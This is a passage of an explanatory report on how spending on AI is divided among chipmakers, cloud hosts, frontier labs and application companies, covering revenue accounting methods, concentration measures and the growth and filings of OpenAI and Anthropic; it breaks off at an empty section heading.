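# Who captures the value of AI: concentration in a few frontier labs or spread across many companies

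## Which firms make up the AI industry, and what does capturing value mean?

The AI industry consists of the companies that supply chips, run data centers, train models and sell finished products to businesses and consumers. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, has been a large commercial market only since about 2023. Customers pay subscriptions and usage fees, and the firms that receive this money use some of it to pay their suppliers, which then pay their own. People disagree about how much each firm keeps, partly because they often measure different things.

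### The four layers

Analysts usually divide the AI industry into layers by stage of supply. In the chip layer, Nvidia designs processors for AI. Companies in the hosting layer buy those chips, install them in data centers and rent out the computing power. They include the hyperscalers, which are the largest general cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), and newer "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out AI chips. In the model layer, frontier labs such as Anthropic train models at or near the best available capability. In the application layer, Harvey sells finished AI tools to lawyers and pays other companies for most of its model use.

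Many of the largest firms work in more than one layer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell both access to their models and their own applications. According to Sacra, Anthropic lets developers embed its Claude models in their products, either directly or through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and competes with some of those developers through its coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI has ChatGPT and a coding tool, Codex. Google has its Gemini assistant, a cloud business and its own AI chips.

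Ownership makes these firms even harder to separate. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, own stakes in it and resell its models to their own cloud customers. When a business spends money on Claude, Amazon can therefore benefit as a supplier, a shareholder and a reseller.

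### One payment of $100

Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives a worked example from a June 2026 report by the research firm Exponential View. A customer pays $100 to Cursor, a coding application. Cursor sends the customer's requests to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and pays that lab about $60, priced per token (a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one). The lab then pays a cloud company about $30 for the machines it needs for inference, which means running a trained model to serve users.

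| Firm | Revenue | Paid to the next firm | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding application | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Lab | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud company | $30 | not included | $30 |
| Total | $190 | $90 | $100 |

The three firms' revenues add up to $190 of "AI revenue", although the customer spent only $100. Value added, a firm's revenue minus what it pays suppliers in other layers, avoids counting the same money more than once. The three firms' value added is $40, $30 and $30, which adds up to $100.

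The revenue total also depends on whether the same company owns the model and the coding tool. If the customer leaves Cursor and spends the $100 on the lab's own coding tool, the lab books $100 in revenue and the cloud company books $30. Summed revenue falls from $190 to $130, even though the customer spends the same amount. The lab's value added rises from $30 to $70.

Chips are missing from the chain because cloud companies buy them ahead of time and spread the cost over the chips' working life, typically about six years. Part of the cloud company's $30 covers chips it bought earlier from Nvidia. Nvidia's sales this year mostly reflect what cloud companies expect customers to pay later, so those sales can far exceed what customers are paying now.

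AI firms pay each other large sums. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ*. Most of that is a cost to OpenAI and a sale to Microsoft, so a count of customers' spending should include it at most once.

### Five things that "value" can mean

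Claims about who captures the value of AI may refer to revenue, value added, profit, market value or the benefit to users. These can differ widely within one company, as Anthropic's recent accounts show.

Revenue is what a firm earns from sales. Rijo reports that Anthropic's was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. Public discussion more often uses the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report that says Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. With $2 billion of usage sales over 28 days and $500 million of monthly subscription revenue, the run rate would be $26 billion + $6 billion = $32 billion.

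For a fast-growing firm, the run rate is well above the year's actual sales. If monthly revenue rises steadily from zero in January to $1 billion in December, the December run rate is $12 billion, but the year's revenue is $6 billion. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion and revenue for the year of $4.585 billion.

The same filing has enough data to estimate value added. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $11.555 billion, and computing costs took 48 percent of it, which leaves about $6 billion. Subtracting the share that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude would lower this further. In the first quarter of 2025 computing costs were 251 percent of revenue, so Anthropic's value added was negative and investors covered the shortfall.

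Profit depends on which costs one subtracts. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. In the $100 example it cannot exceed 40 percent for the application or 50 percent for the lab. Operating profit also takes off research, training, salaries and marketing, and net profit takes off financing items as well. Anthropic's first half of 2026 produced all of the following results, the last two from Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*:

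| Measure, first half of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Net result | loss of $80.7 billion |
| Operating result | loss of $693 million |
| Adjusted operating result, before stock-based pay and some other items | profit of $1.62 billion |
| Free cash flow | inflow of about $3.45 billion |

The net loss is mostly an accounting effect. About $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar claims, which investors can exchange for shares. The company recorded a larger expense for these claims as its value rose, but no cash left the firm. The adjusted figure makes the result look too good because it leaves out $2.2 billion of stock pay, a real cost to existing owners. The operating result is the most useful of the four figures for judging who keeps customers' money. It turned positive in the second quarter, at $974 million, the only profitable quarter among those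 Anthropic disclosed.

Market value is the price investors put on all of a firm's shares, based on the profits they expect. Anthropic sold shares at $83 for its stock market debut on November 19, 2026. They rose as high as $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of roughly $1.7 trillion. The company's market value fell by more than 15 percent between the day's high and the close, although what its customers were paying had not changed.

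The benefit to users doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Economists use the term consumer surplus for the gap between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates this surplus by asking people how much money they would accept to give up generative AI. Someone who gives up a paid service also saves its price, so the answer measures only the benefit beyond the price. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the surplus in the United States at $172 billion a year by early 2026. Survey answers like these are weaker evidence than audited sales, but even as a rough figure the estimate is large.

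Consumer surplus is also easy to misread. Business Engineer compares a monthly surplus of about $14 billion with about $11 billion of revenue and concludes that $3–4 billion a month does not appear on income statements. Under the Stanford lab's definition, none of the $14 billion appears there, because surplus is the value users get beyond what they pay.

Value capture is the part of the benefit a product creates that its seller keeps as profit. A firm with very high revenue can still capture little if most of that revenue goes on costs. Suppose the customer in the earlier example would have paid up to $150 for the coding tool, and the firms in the chain keep $10 between them after all their costs. The firms capture $10 of the $150 benefit, the customer keeps $50, and the other $90 goes on costs such as wages, electricity and equipment.

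### Gross and net accounting

Even revenue, the simplest of the five, has no single definition when a cloud company resells a lab's model. Mills (2026) explains the difference in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, an Axios article from October 2026. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic uses gross accounting, recording the full $100 as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales and records only its own share. US accounting rules permit both methods, depending on which firm controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

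The choice of method changed OpenAI's run rate by $20 billion. The run rate was $50 billion by OpenAI's own method. News outlets had published a figure of about $70 billion in September, which was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). OpenAI's run rate was almost a quarter smaller than that by its own method and slightly larger by Anthropic's, but Anthropic had more than two further months to grow in the meantime.

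The conversion is also inexact. 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that investors who tried to compare the two labs on the same basis concluded that they lacked the information to do so accurately.

The accounting method doesn't change profit in dollars, but it changes ratios such as gross margin. Say the cloud provider keeps $20 of the $100 and serving the customer costs the lab $40. The lab has $40 left under either method. Anthropic books its cloud partners' portion under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In this example, a lab using that method would report a gross margin of 60 percent (60 out of 100), while a lab using net accounting would report 50 percent (40 out of 80). Comparing the two labs' gross margins therefore requires the same correction as comparing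 their revenues.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the two-firm share, the combined sales of the two largest firms divided by the sales of the whole market. Deciding which sales belong to that market is the hard part.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had a revenue run rate of about $20 billion and Anthropic about $9 billion. Every other dedicated model developer, including the Chinese labs and the French company Mistral, was below $1 billion, according to Epoch AI, the research group that published You and Bye's article. Even if five others had each reached $1 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had $29 billion of the $34 billion total, or about 85 percent.

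Exponential View put total spending on generative AI at an annual rate of about $175 billion in June 2026. If that is the market, the two labs' combined run rate of $105 billion in August gives them a 60 percent share. But Evans (2026), an independent technology analyst, had Anthropic at $47 billion and OpenAI at a little over $30 billion around the start of June, which gives 44 percent. The shares differ this much because sales grew so fast between those dates. Both percentages also mix Anthropic's gross figure with OpenAI's net one, and both include money that the labs pass on to cloud companies.

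A two-firm share cannot distinguish an even split from a lopsided one. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) can. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, in percentage points:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 on the index. A market split evenly between two firms scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, while one split 90–10 scores 90² + 10² = 8,200, although the top two firms hold 100 percent of the market in both cases. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

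For the seven developers above, the shares are about 58.8 percent, 26.5 percent and 2.9 percent for each of the other five. Squaring and adding them gives roughly 4,200, equivalent to 2.4 equal firms. Exponential View counts tokens instead of dollars and gets only 1,594 for the model layer, equivalent to more than six. The two calculations differ in date and in the firms they include (Google is absent from the first because it is not a dedicated model developer), so the gap is only indicative. Most of it probably arises because developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, account for a growing share of tokens and charge little for them. The model layer is therefore much more concentrated by revenue than by use.

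### Why published totals differ fortyfold

Calculating any share also requires a total, and the published totals for 2025 range from $37 billion to nearly $1.5 trillion. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares four of them.

| Estimate for 2025 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | Companies' spending on generative AI, from a survey of 495 US decision-makers |
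| Sum of sellers' disclosed run rates | $100–135 billion | AI revenue of labs, clouds and software firms worldwide, without chips or resale |
| IDC | $307 billion | Businesses' spending on AI software, services and related hardware, including older kinds of AI |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | All of the above, more broadly defined, plus phones, PCs, servers and chips |

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveys business buyers, so it leaves out consumers' subscriptions. Gartner, a market research company, counts so broadly that the largest item in its total is smartphones with generative AI features, at $298 billion. Chips and AI servers together add another $477 billion. Cloud companies buy much of this hardware to rent out computing power, and what their customers later pay for that computing power is a separate sale.

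Removing overlaps sharply reduces Dubach's own sum of sellers' revenue. The disclosed figures add up to about $386 billion. Excluding chip sales, most of which go to cloud companies already on the list, lowers the total to about $131 billion. He then removes resale, such as the roughly $11 billion counted in both Microsoft's AI revenue and OpenAI's, and makes some smaller adjustments to reach $123 billion. That figure is a run rate from around the turn of the year, and actual revenue for 2025 was lower.

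Models' share of AI spending depends heavily on which total is used. Generative AI models account for $14.2 billion of Gartner's total, less than 1 percent. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies pay a similar amount for access to models, $12.5 billion, but that is about a third of its $37 billion total. Totals that count each customer dollar once, as Exponential View tries to do, are suitable for working out who ends up with customers' money. Its founder, Azeem Azhar, says in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that its estimate is $110 billion for the year to June 2026, excluding China.

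### Who gets the money, and who can build the models

Who gets the money that AI brings in is a separate question from who can build the models. The few firms able to make something difficult don't necessarily collect most of the profit from it, as chipmaking shows. The cost of a leading-edge chip factory has doubled about every four years, Evans notes, and the number of manufacturers at the cutting edge has fallen from dozens to one, Taiwan's TSMC. Apple depends on TSMC for the chips in its products, but it earned more than twice TSMC's $56 billion last year.

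A company's revenue can also be small relative to its technical ability. In late 2025, the Chinese labs, Mistral and xAI all had the skill and equipment to train large models, but each was taking in less than $1 billion a year, while OpenAI was taking in about $20 billion.

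## How is the money spent on AI divided between chips, clouds, labs and applications?

Three analysts in 2026 gave different answers about which layer of the AI industry gets the most money. Exponential View put hosting companies first, with about four-fifths of the total. Apoorv Agrawal, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter Capital, put chipmakers first, with about 70 percent of revenue. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, put applications first, with 40 percent of gross profit. They disagree mostly because they counted different things, especially chips, which only Agrawal included.

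### Counting each customer dollar once

Exponential View's June 2026 report draws on the broadest evidence. The firm's analysts built financial models of more than 1,000 companies to estimate each layer's value added. The big cloud providers don't report their AI businesses separately, so the analysts modeled those too. They then checked the results against what they knew about chip purchases and data-center power. Azhar, the firm's founder, told Excess Returns that every figure has a confidence rating but that the work is not an audit. The firm's forecasts from 2025 had turned out too low, partly because Anthropic did so well. Azhar is an investor as well as a writer, but he has less obvious reason than the other two analysts to favor a particular layer.

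Business Engineer gives the report's division of the money between layers:

| Layer | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 89% | 82% |
| Labs | 8% | 11% |
| Applications | 3% | 7% |

Azhar put the labs' share at 9 percent in early 2025. It rose to 11 percent in a year while total revenue tripled, so the labs' portion grew about 3.7 times in dollars (3 × 11 ÷ 9).

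The economist DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, reads the same report a little differently. In DeLong's reading, $22.5 billion (75 percent) of the roughly $30 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026 went to data-center operators, $5 billion (17 percent) to labs and $2.5 billion (8 percent) to application companies. The difference between the two readings shows how imprecise these figures are, but hosting receives by far the largest share in both.

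Both versions are very different from the 40–30–30 split of the coding customer's $100. Training probably explains much of the difference. Azhar says the total includes what OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs pay cloud companies for training capacity. Labs often pay for this with investors' money rather than customers' money, but the cloud company still records a sale. The 82 percent is therefore a share of customers' and investors' spending combined.

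It is also a share from before the hosting companies subtract depreciation, the yearly portion of what their equipment cost. According to Business Engineer, AI revenue at the hyperscalers and neoclouds had 19 percent of "headroom" over depreciation in the first quarter of 2026, which means depreciation took about 81 cents of each dollar. Applied to the table above, that gives a rough division of every $100 spent:

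- $66 covers the hosting companies' equipment
- $16 is left for the hosting companies, which still have to pay for electricity, staff and interest
- $11 stays with the labs
- $7 stays with the application companies

Chips make up about 60 percent of the cost of a new data center, so a large part of that $66 went to Nvidia and other chip companies when the hosts bought the machines. In Exponential View's figures, hosts receive the largest share of the money but don't appear to keep most of it.

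### Adding up every layer's sales

Agrawal puts the chips in directly. He adds up annual sales in three layers, which he calls semiconductors, infrastructure and apps, and he has done so twice. Fighter's World, in *AI Supercycle Economics Part 1*, summarizes both rounds:

| Layer | April 2024 | Share | Early 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $75 billion | 83% | $300 billion | 69% |
| Infrastructure | $10 billion | 11% | $75 billion | 17% |
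| Applications | $5 billion | 6% | $60 billion | 14% |
| Total | $90 billion | | $435 billion | |

Chips take an even larger share of gross profit than of revenue. Agrawal put their share of gross profit at 87 percent for 2024, according to andmaverick's *The AI Stack Isn't Flipping*, and Fighter's World puts it at 79 percent for 2026. According to the transcript 赵 published in *知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课*, Agrawal told a Stanford class in spring 2026 that Nvidia's data-center business has a gross margin of about 75 percent, and guessed that applications have margins between 0 and 30 percent.

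His best-known claim is that 75 percent of the revenue AI added over two years went to chips. 华尔街见闻's *AI应用收入暴涨10倍，为什么钱还是被英伟达赚走了？* puts the added revenue at about $350 billion, and 赵 puts it at about $300 billion. In the table, chip sales rose by $225 billion and total sales by $345 billion, so chips took 65 percent of the increase. Their share reaches 75 percent only if the total rose by $300 billion. The data therefore support only a rough range of two-thirds to three-quarters.

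Cloud companies buy chips ahead of demand, and spending on chips now far exceeds revenue from generative AI. DeLong compares the $30 billion that generative AI brought in during the first quarter of 2026 with $81.6 billion paid to Nvidia and $15 billion paid to other chip designers. According to Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, the hyperscalers' combined AI capital spending rose from about $235 billion in 2024 to $431 billion in 2025, and their guidance for 2026 totals $775 billion. The industry's money comes from venture capital, corporate bonds and private credit as well as product revenue. Chip sales have kept growing since Agrawal's count. Tunguz reports in *Semiconductors* that Nvidia forecast sales of $108 billion for its third quarter.

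Agrawal acknowledged the timing problem in his lecture, saying that chip building runs in cycles of five or six years while application revenue reflects what people are buying now. His total also counts some money more than once, such as OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

The way Agrawal sorts companies matters nearly as much as the chips. He has no separate layer for models, so revenue from ChatGPT and Claude goes under applications. He splits Google three ways, with its own AI chips under semiconductors, its cloud under infrastructure and Gemini under applications. As a result, two companies hold about 90 percent of his application revenue. (Fighter's World says 75 percent, but its own figures of roughly $25 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic come to 92 percent of $60 billion.)

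That leaves about $5 billion for every other application company, which is surely too little. When a student asked about Salesforce, Agrawal replied that he counts such companies by what they spend on models, because their public accounts rarely separate out AI revenue. If an established software company charges $50 for an AI feature and pays a lab $10 to run it, only the $10 is counted. His figure for the application layer is therefore mainly the frontier labs' sales, plus the revenue of a few independent companies.

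Agrawal has a financial interest in the companies at the top of his chart. Altimeter owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East*, and Agrawal has backed Glean, an application company, and Baseten, which runs models for other companies. Although his estimate that chipmakers now take nearly everything goes against those interests, his forecast that money will move toward applications favors them.

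### Gross profit per watt

Tunguz used a third method in November 2026. Electricity companies charge by the kilowatt-hour, neoclouds by the hour of chip time and applications by the task, so he converted every price into dollars per watt of data-center power per year. He took the lower layers' prices from company filings and market data, and modeled the rest. The gross profits below follow from those prices:

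| Seller | Price per watt per year | Gross profit | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | $0.80 | $0.80 | 3% |
| Data-center operator | $1.98 | $1.18 | 5% |
| Neocloud | $9.00 | $7.02 | 28% |
| Inference vendor | $15.00 | $6.00 | 24% |
| Application | $25.00 | $10.00 | 40% |

(He had no figure for the power company's costs, so its whole price counts as profit.)

The application's 40 percent share of the gross profit follows from Tunguz's assumption that application companies have a 40 percent gross margin, which also gives the $25 price: $15 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = $25. The gross profits in the chain add up to the $25 that the customer pays, so the application's share of them always equals the margin he assumes. With a margin of 20 percent, the price would be $18.75, the application would get 20 percent of the gross profit, and the neocloud would get the largest share, 37 percent. The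 neocloud gets a larger share than the application at any application margin below about 32 percent.

Agrawal's guess of 0 to 30 percent is entirely below that line. DVC's *State of AI*, from another venture investor, gives a range of 25 to 60 percent, which straddles it. So which layer leads depends on a number that well-informed investors disagree widely about.

Tunguz modeled the "inference vendor" in this chain as a business that runs a model with 552 billion parameters, pays $9 for computing power and bills $15. It doesn't pay to train a frontier model, so it isn't a frontier lab either. In that respect it resembles a company that serves somebody else's open-weight model more than it resembles OpenAI.

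A frontier lab can charge much more. In August Tunguz (2026) quoted Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, or $50 per watt, on computing power that costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. If a lab charging $50 replaces the vendor and the other assumptions stay the same, the customer's price rises to about $83. The lab then gets 49 percent of the gross profit, the application 40 percent and the neocloud 8 percent. Fifty dollars is a peak figure, and Patel's point was that Anthropic could put the resulting profit into training. Still, the substitution shows that the 24 percent figure is a poor guide to frontier labs.

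The chain also leaves out chips, because the neocloud's 28 percent is gross profit before depreciation. CoreWeave, whose prices Tunguz used, recorded depreciation and amortization equal to about half of its revenue in the third quarter. Deducting these costs at the same rate would reduce the neocloud's share to about 9 percent, and the difference would pay for equipment.

Tunguz warns that the estimate "carries meaningful error," and its inputs are changing quickly. The $9 is an average across CoreWeave's existing contracts, while new four- and five-year contracts cost $20 to $25 per watt. An inference vendor that paid $20 and still billed $15 would lose money on every customer, so either customers will pay more or some company in the chain will keep less.

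### One set of accounts, three winners

The effect of the counting method is easiest to see when the businesses stay the same. Suppose the coding customer again spends $100, with $60 going on to the lab and $30 to the cloud company. The lab also spends $50 of its investors' money renting machines for training, and the cloud company buys $250 of chips because it expects demand to grow.

| Method | Chips | Cloud | Lab | Application | Largest |
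|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential View: value added, plus training purchases | not included | $80 | $30 | $40 | Cloud |
| Agrawal: sales | $250 | $80 | $60 | $100 | Chips |
| Tunguz: gross profit on serving customers | not included | $30 | $30 | $40 | Application |

Agrawal would combine the lab and the application into one layer of $160, which is still well below chips. The cloud company drops from $80 to $30 in the last row because that method leaves out training. The chip figures are useful for seeing where investment is going this year, and the gross profits are useful for judging whether a coding application can make money.

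The lab collected $60 from the application and paid the cloud company $80, so it is $20 short before paying its researchers. None of the three rows shows this shortfall.

### Why labs collect more than they keep

Epoch AI put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year in August 2026, about half of a market approaching $200 billion. Exponential View estimates that all the labs together keep only 11 percent. Both estimates can be roughly right, because the first is of revenue and the second is of value added. If labs take in $50 of every $100 spent on AI and keep $11, they pass $39 to cloud companies.

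The money a lab has left after paying for inference must still cover its other costs. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* describes a lab with $6 billion of revenue and $4 billion of inference costs, which leaves a gross profit of $2 billion. Sales and marketing take $0.5 billion of that, and legal, office and administrative costs take another $0.2 billion. The remaining $1.3 billion has to cover staff, and then research and training for the next model.

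Exponential View's estimate of 11 percent for all labs combined covers the first quarter of 2026 and is probably already too low, though. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone had about $6 billion left after computing costs. Spending in June was running at $175 billion a year, or $44 billion a quarter, and the quarter's actual total must have been lower because spending was still rising. Anthropic would therefore have kept about 14 percent or more of the total, before subtracting the cut that cloud companies take when they resell Claude.

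### Will AI come to resemble cloud software?

In cloud software, applications get the most money, infrastructure gets less and chips get the least. The order is reversed in AI, and Agrawal calls this an inverted triangle and expects it to flip eventually.

Software companies have gross margins of 80 or even 90 percent because, once a program is written, supplying it to another million people costs almost nothing. An AI company has to use expensive processors for every request, which lowers its margin. On a $20 monthly subscription, a gross margin of 85 percent leaves $17, while one of 30 percent leaves $6. Wing VC's *Software Ate the World Now Hardware Is Eating Software* describes how high software margins drew investors out of chips and into software for about twenty years, and argues that AI is now drawing them back to chips.

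Agrawal has given different forecasts of how soon the triangle will change shape. In May 2026 he told Murawczyk, who interviewed him for the *Stanford Review*, that it might be a rectangle within a year and would ultimately invert, because "it's happened in every supercycle." He told his students that the present shape could last about ten years, possibly longer. 华尔街见闻 reports a range of five to fifteen years, or perhaps never.

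The shares have been moving in the direction Agrawal predicts. In his data, applications had one-fifteenth of the chip layer's sales in 2024 and one-fifth in early 2026. If that ratio keeps tripling every two years, applications will catch up with chips in early 2029. In Exponential View's data, the combined share of labs and applications rose from 11 to 18 percent in two years. At the same pace, they would overtake hosting around the middle of 2031. These are crude extrapolations from two points each, but they show that a reversal could happen within several years if recent growth continues.

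Agrawal gave Murawczyk figures that look even more favorable: $300 billion for chips, $150 billion for infrastructure and $100 billion for applications. Chips would then have 55 percent of the total, down from 69 percent in his estimate from earlier in the year. Infrastructure revenue is unlikely to have doubled so quickly, so some of the change probably reflects rounding or different definitions.

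The appeal to history is weaker than it sounds. Another Wing VC essay, *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, looks at transistors, bandwidth and electricity, which all became drastically cheaper. Total spending didn't shrink in any of the three cases, but a different group kept the money each time. Wing VC expects AI's profits to gather at the top, with frontier models and firms that control access to customers, and at the bottom, with power and land. Azhar describes another possibility, in which general-purpose assistants replace specialized applications, free models become good enough for most work, and greater efficiency reduces the need for computing power. In that case, every supplier's margin would shrink, and users would keep most of the gains.

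Falling prices alone won't give AI companies the economics of software, because customers have so far responded by using more. Fighter's World estimates that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, use 10 to 100 times as many tokens per interaction. It argues that the triangle can turn over only if demand for computing power starts to grow more slowly than efficiency or Nvidia loses its pricing power. Agrawal suggests the latter could happen if a hyperscaler's own chips prove good enough to replace Nvidia's.

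dslevy, in *From Tokens to Work*, relays a more optimistic argument from SemiAnalysis. Tokens now do more valuable work and cost less to produce, and Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC have not raised their prices to match, so profit is moving up from hardware. If that is the reason, chipmakers could take some of the profit back by charging more.

The application layer in Agrawal's chart consists almost entirely of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas many companies share application revenue in cloud software. If his application layer grew larger than the chip layer, the money would have moved from one dominant chip company to two dominant labs. The available evidence supports the prediction that a larger share will go to companies near the customer, but it gives much less support to the idea that those companies will be as numerous or as profitable as cloud software firms were.

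The split could shift toward applications even if they earned nothing extra. If chip sales fell by half from their early 2026 level and everything else stayed the same, the chip share would drop from 69 to 53 percent, and the application share would rise from 14 to 21 percent with revenue still at $60 billion. Agrawal advises his students to watch the hyperscalers' capital spending plans, since a cutback would suggest that the current arrangement isn't working.

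## How fast are the frontier labs growing, and how secure is their revenue?

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $2 billion at the start of 2024. By October 2026 it was about $131 billion, and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage and can leave at short notice, while many of its contracts for computing power run for years.

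### Revenue since 2023

OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, according to Epoch AI. ChatGPT, which came out that November, lifted its run rate to $1 billion in 2023. Anthropic was far smaller, with revenue of $41 million for the whole of 2023, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The run rates since then are as follows:

| Date | OpenAI (net) | Anthropic (gross) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about $2 billion | $87 million |
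| January 2025 | about $5.5 billion | about $1 billion |
| July–August 2025 | $13 billion | $4 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| May–June 2026 | a little over $30 billion | $47 billion |
| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| October 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion |

OpenAI's first two figures are Epoch AI's totals for the two labs minus Anthropic's run rate, so they are approximate. Anthropic's January 2024 figure comes from Inter Capital, an investment firm, and its July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic (2026) announced the $47 billion figure when it raised money in May.

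The two columns aren't directly comparable because one shows net revenue and the other gross. OpenAI's run rate in September 2026 was about $70 billion when calculated by Anthropic's method.

Anthropic's prospectus also gives actual revenue, which is firmer evidence than run rates. Revenue grew roughly ninefold from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, then roughly twelvefold to $4.6 billion in 2025. It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

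### A one-time jump or repeated growth?

Epoch AI combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue so that sales Anthropic won from OpenAI don't count as growth. The combined run rate tripled in 2024, from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion, and more than quadrupled in 2025, to $30 billion. By August 2026 it had reached $105 billion, a 3.5-fold rise in under eight months. At that pace, it would grow about 7.5-fold in a full year. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in sales rarely double their sales in a year.

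The acceleration may have been a one-time jump caused by coding agents, which became good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT caused a similar jump, increasing OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. If coding agents follow the same pattern, growth will slow once most companies that want them have them.

Alternatively, each gain in capability may open up new uses, such as large software projects or office work outside programming, and start a new wave of adoption. Growth would then continue for as long as the models kept improving. If the two labs' revenue kept tripling every year, it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. Epoch AI doesn't consider this a reasonable forecast, but the calculation shows that growth must either slow within a few years or transform the economy.

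Growth has slowed since August. The latest run rates total $131 billion, about 25 percent more than in August. At that quarterly rate, revenue would grow about 2.4-fold in a year (1.25⁴), which is slower than in 2024. The slowdown fits the one-time jump better, but one slow quarter is weak evidence. Anthropic's quarterly growth also dropped to 48 percent at the end of 2025, but its revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters.

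Epoch AI argues that if the two labs' combined revenue run rate exceeds $300 billion in August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving then, because existing capabilities will take years to spread. At their recent pace of growth, the labs would reach about $275 billion by that date.

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less, and concludes that new models seem key to growth. The percentage is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because customers also move existing work to the newest model. If a company spending $100 a month on one Claude model switches to its successor and spends the same amount, Anthropic's revenue doesn't grow, but the full $100 now counts as revenue from a new model.

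The percentage is a better measure of how quickly a lab's products age. Models at least six months old now bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and if Anthropic released nothing for six months, all its models would be that old. Customers might keep using them if no rival had anything better, but Anthropic can't count on that.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, is dated October 26 and includes accounts through the end of June. An amendment on November 2 added unaudited third-quarter results, and the company filed another update on November 10.

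| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing as share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | –$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | –$0.57 billion |

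The quarterly figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Some first-quarter figures were calculated by subtracting one published total from another.

Anthropic blamed two items for its return to an operating loss. It spent $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's computing bill, on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. If the short-term capacity had cost, say, 30 percent less, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $0.9 billion.

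Lower prices explain little of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47 percent.

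Anthropic's sales then picked up. Its annual revenue run rate was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, about a fifth higher than its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Anthropic calculates the run rate from internal data that no outside party has verified. The company also warns that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026).

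### Who pays Anthropic

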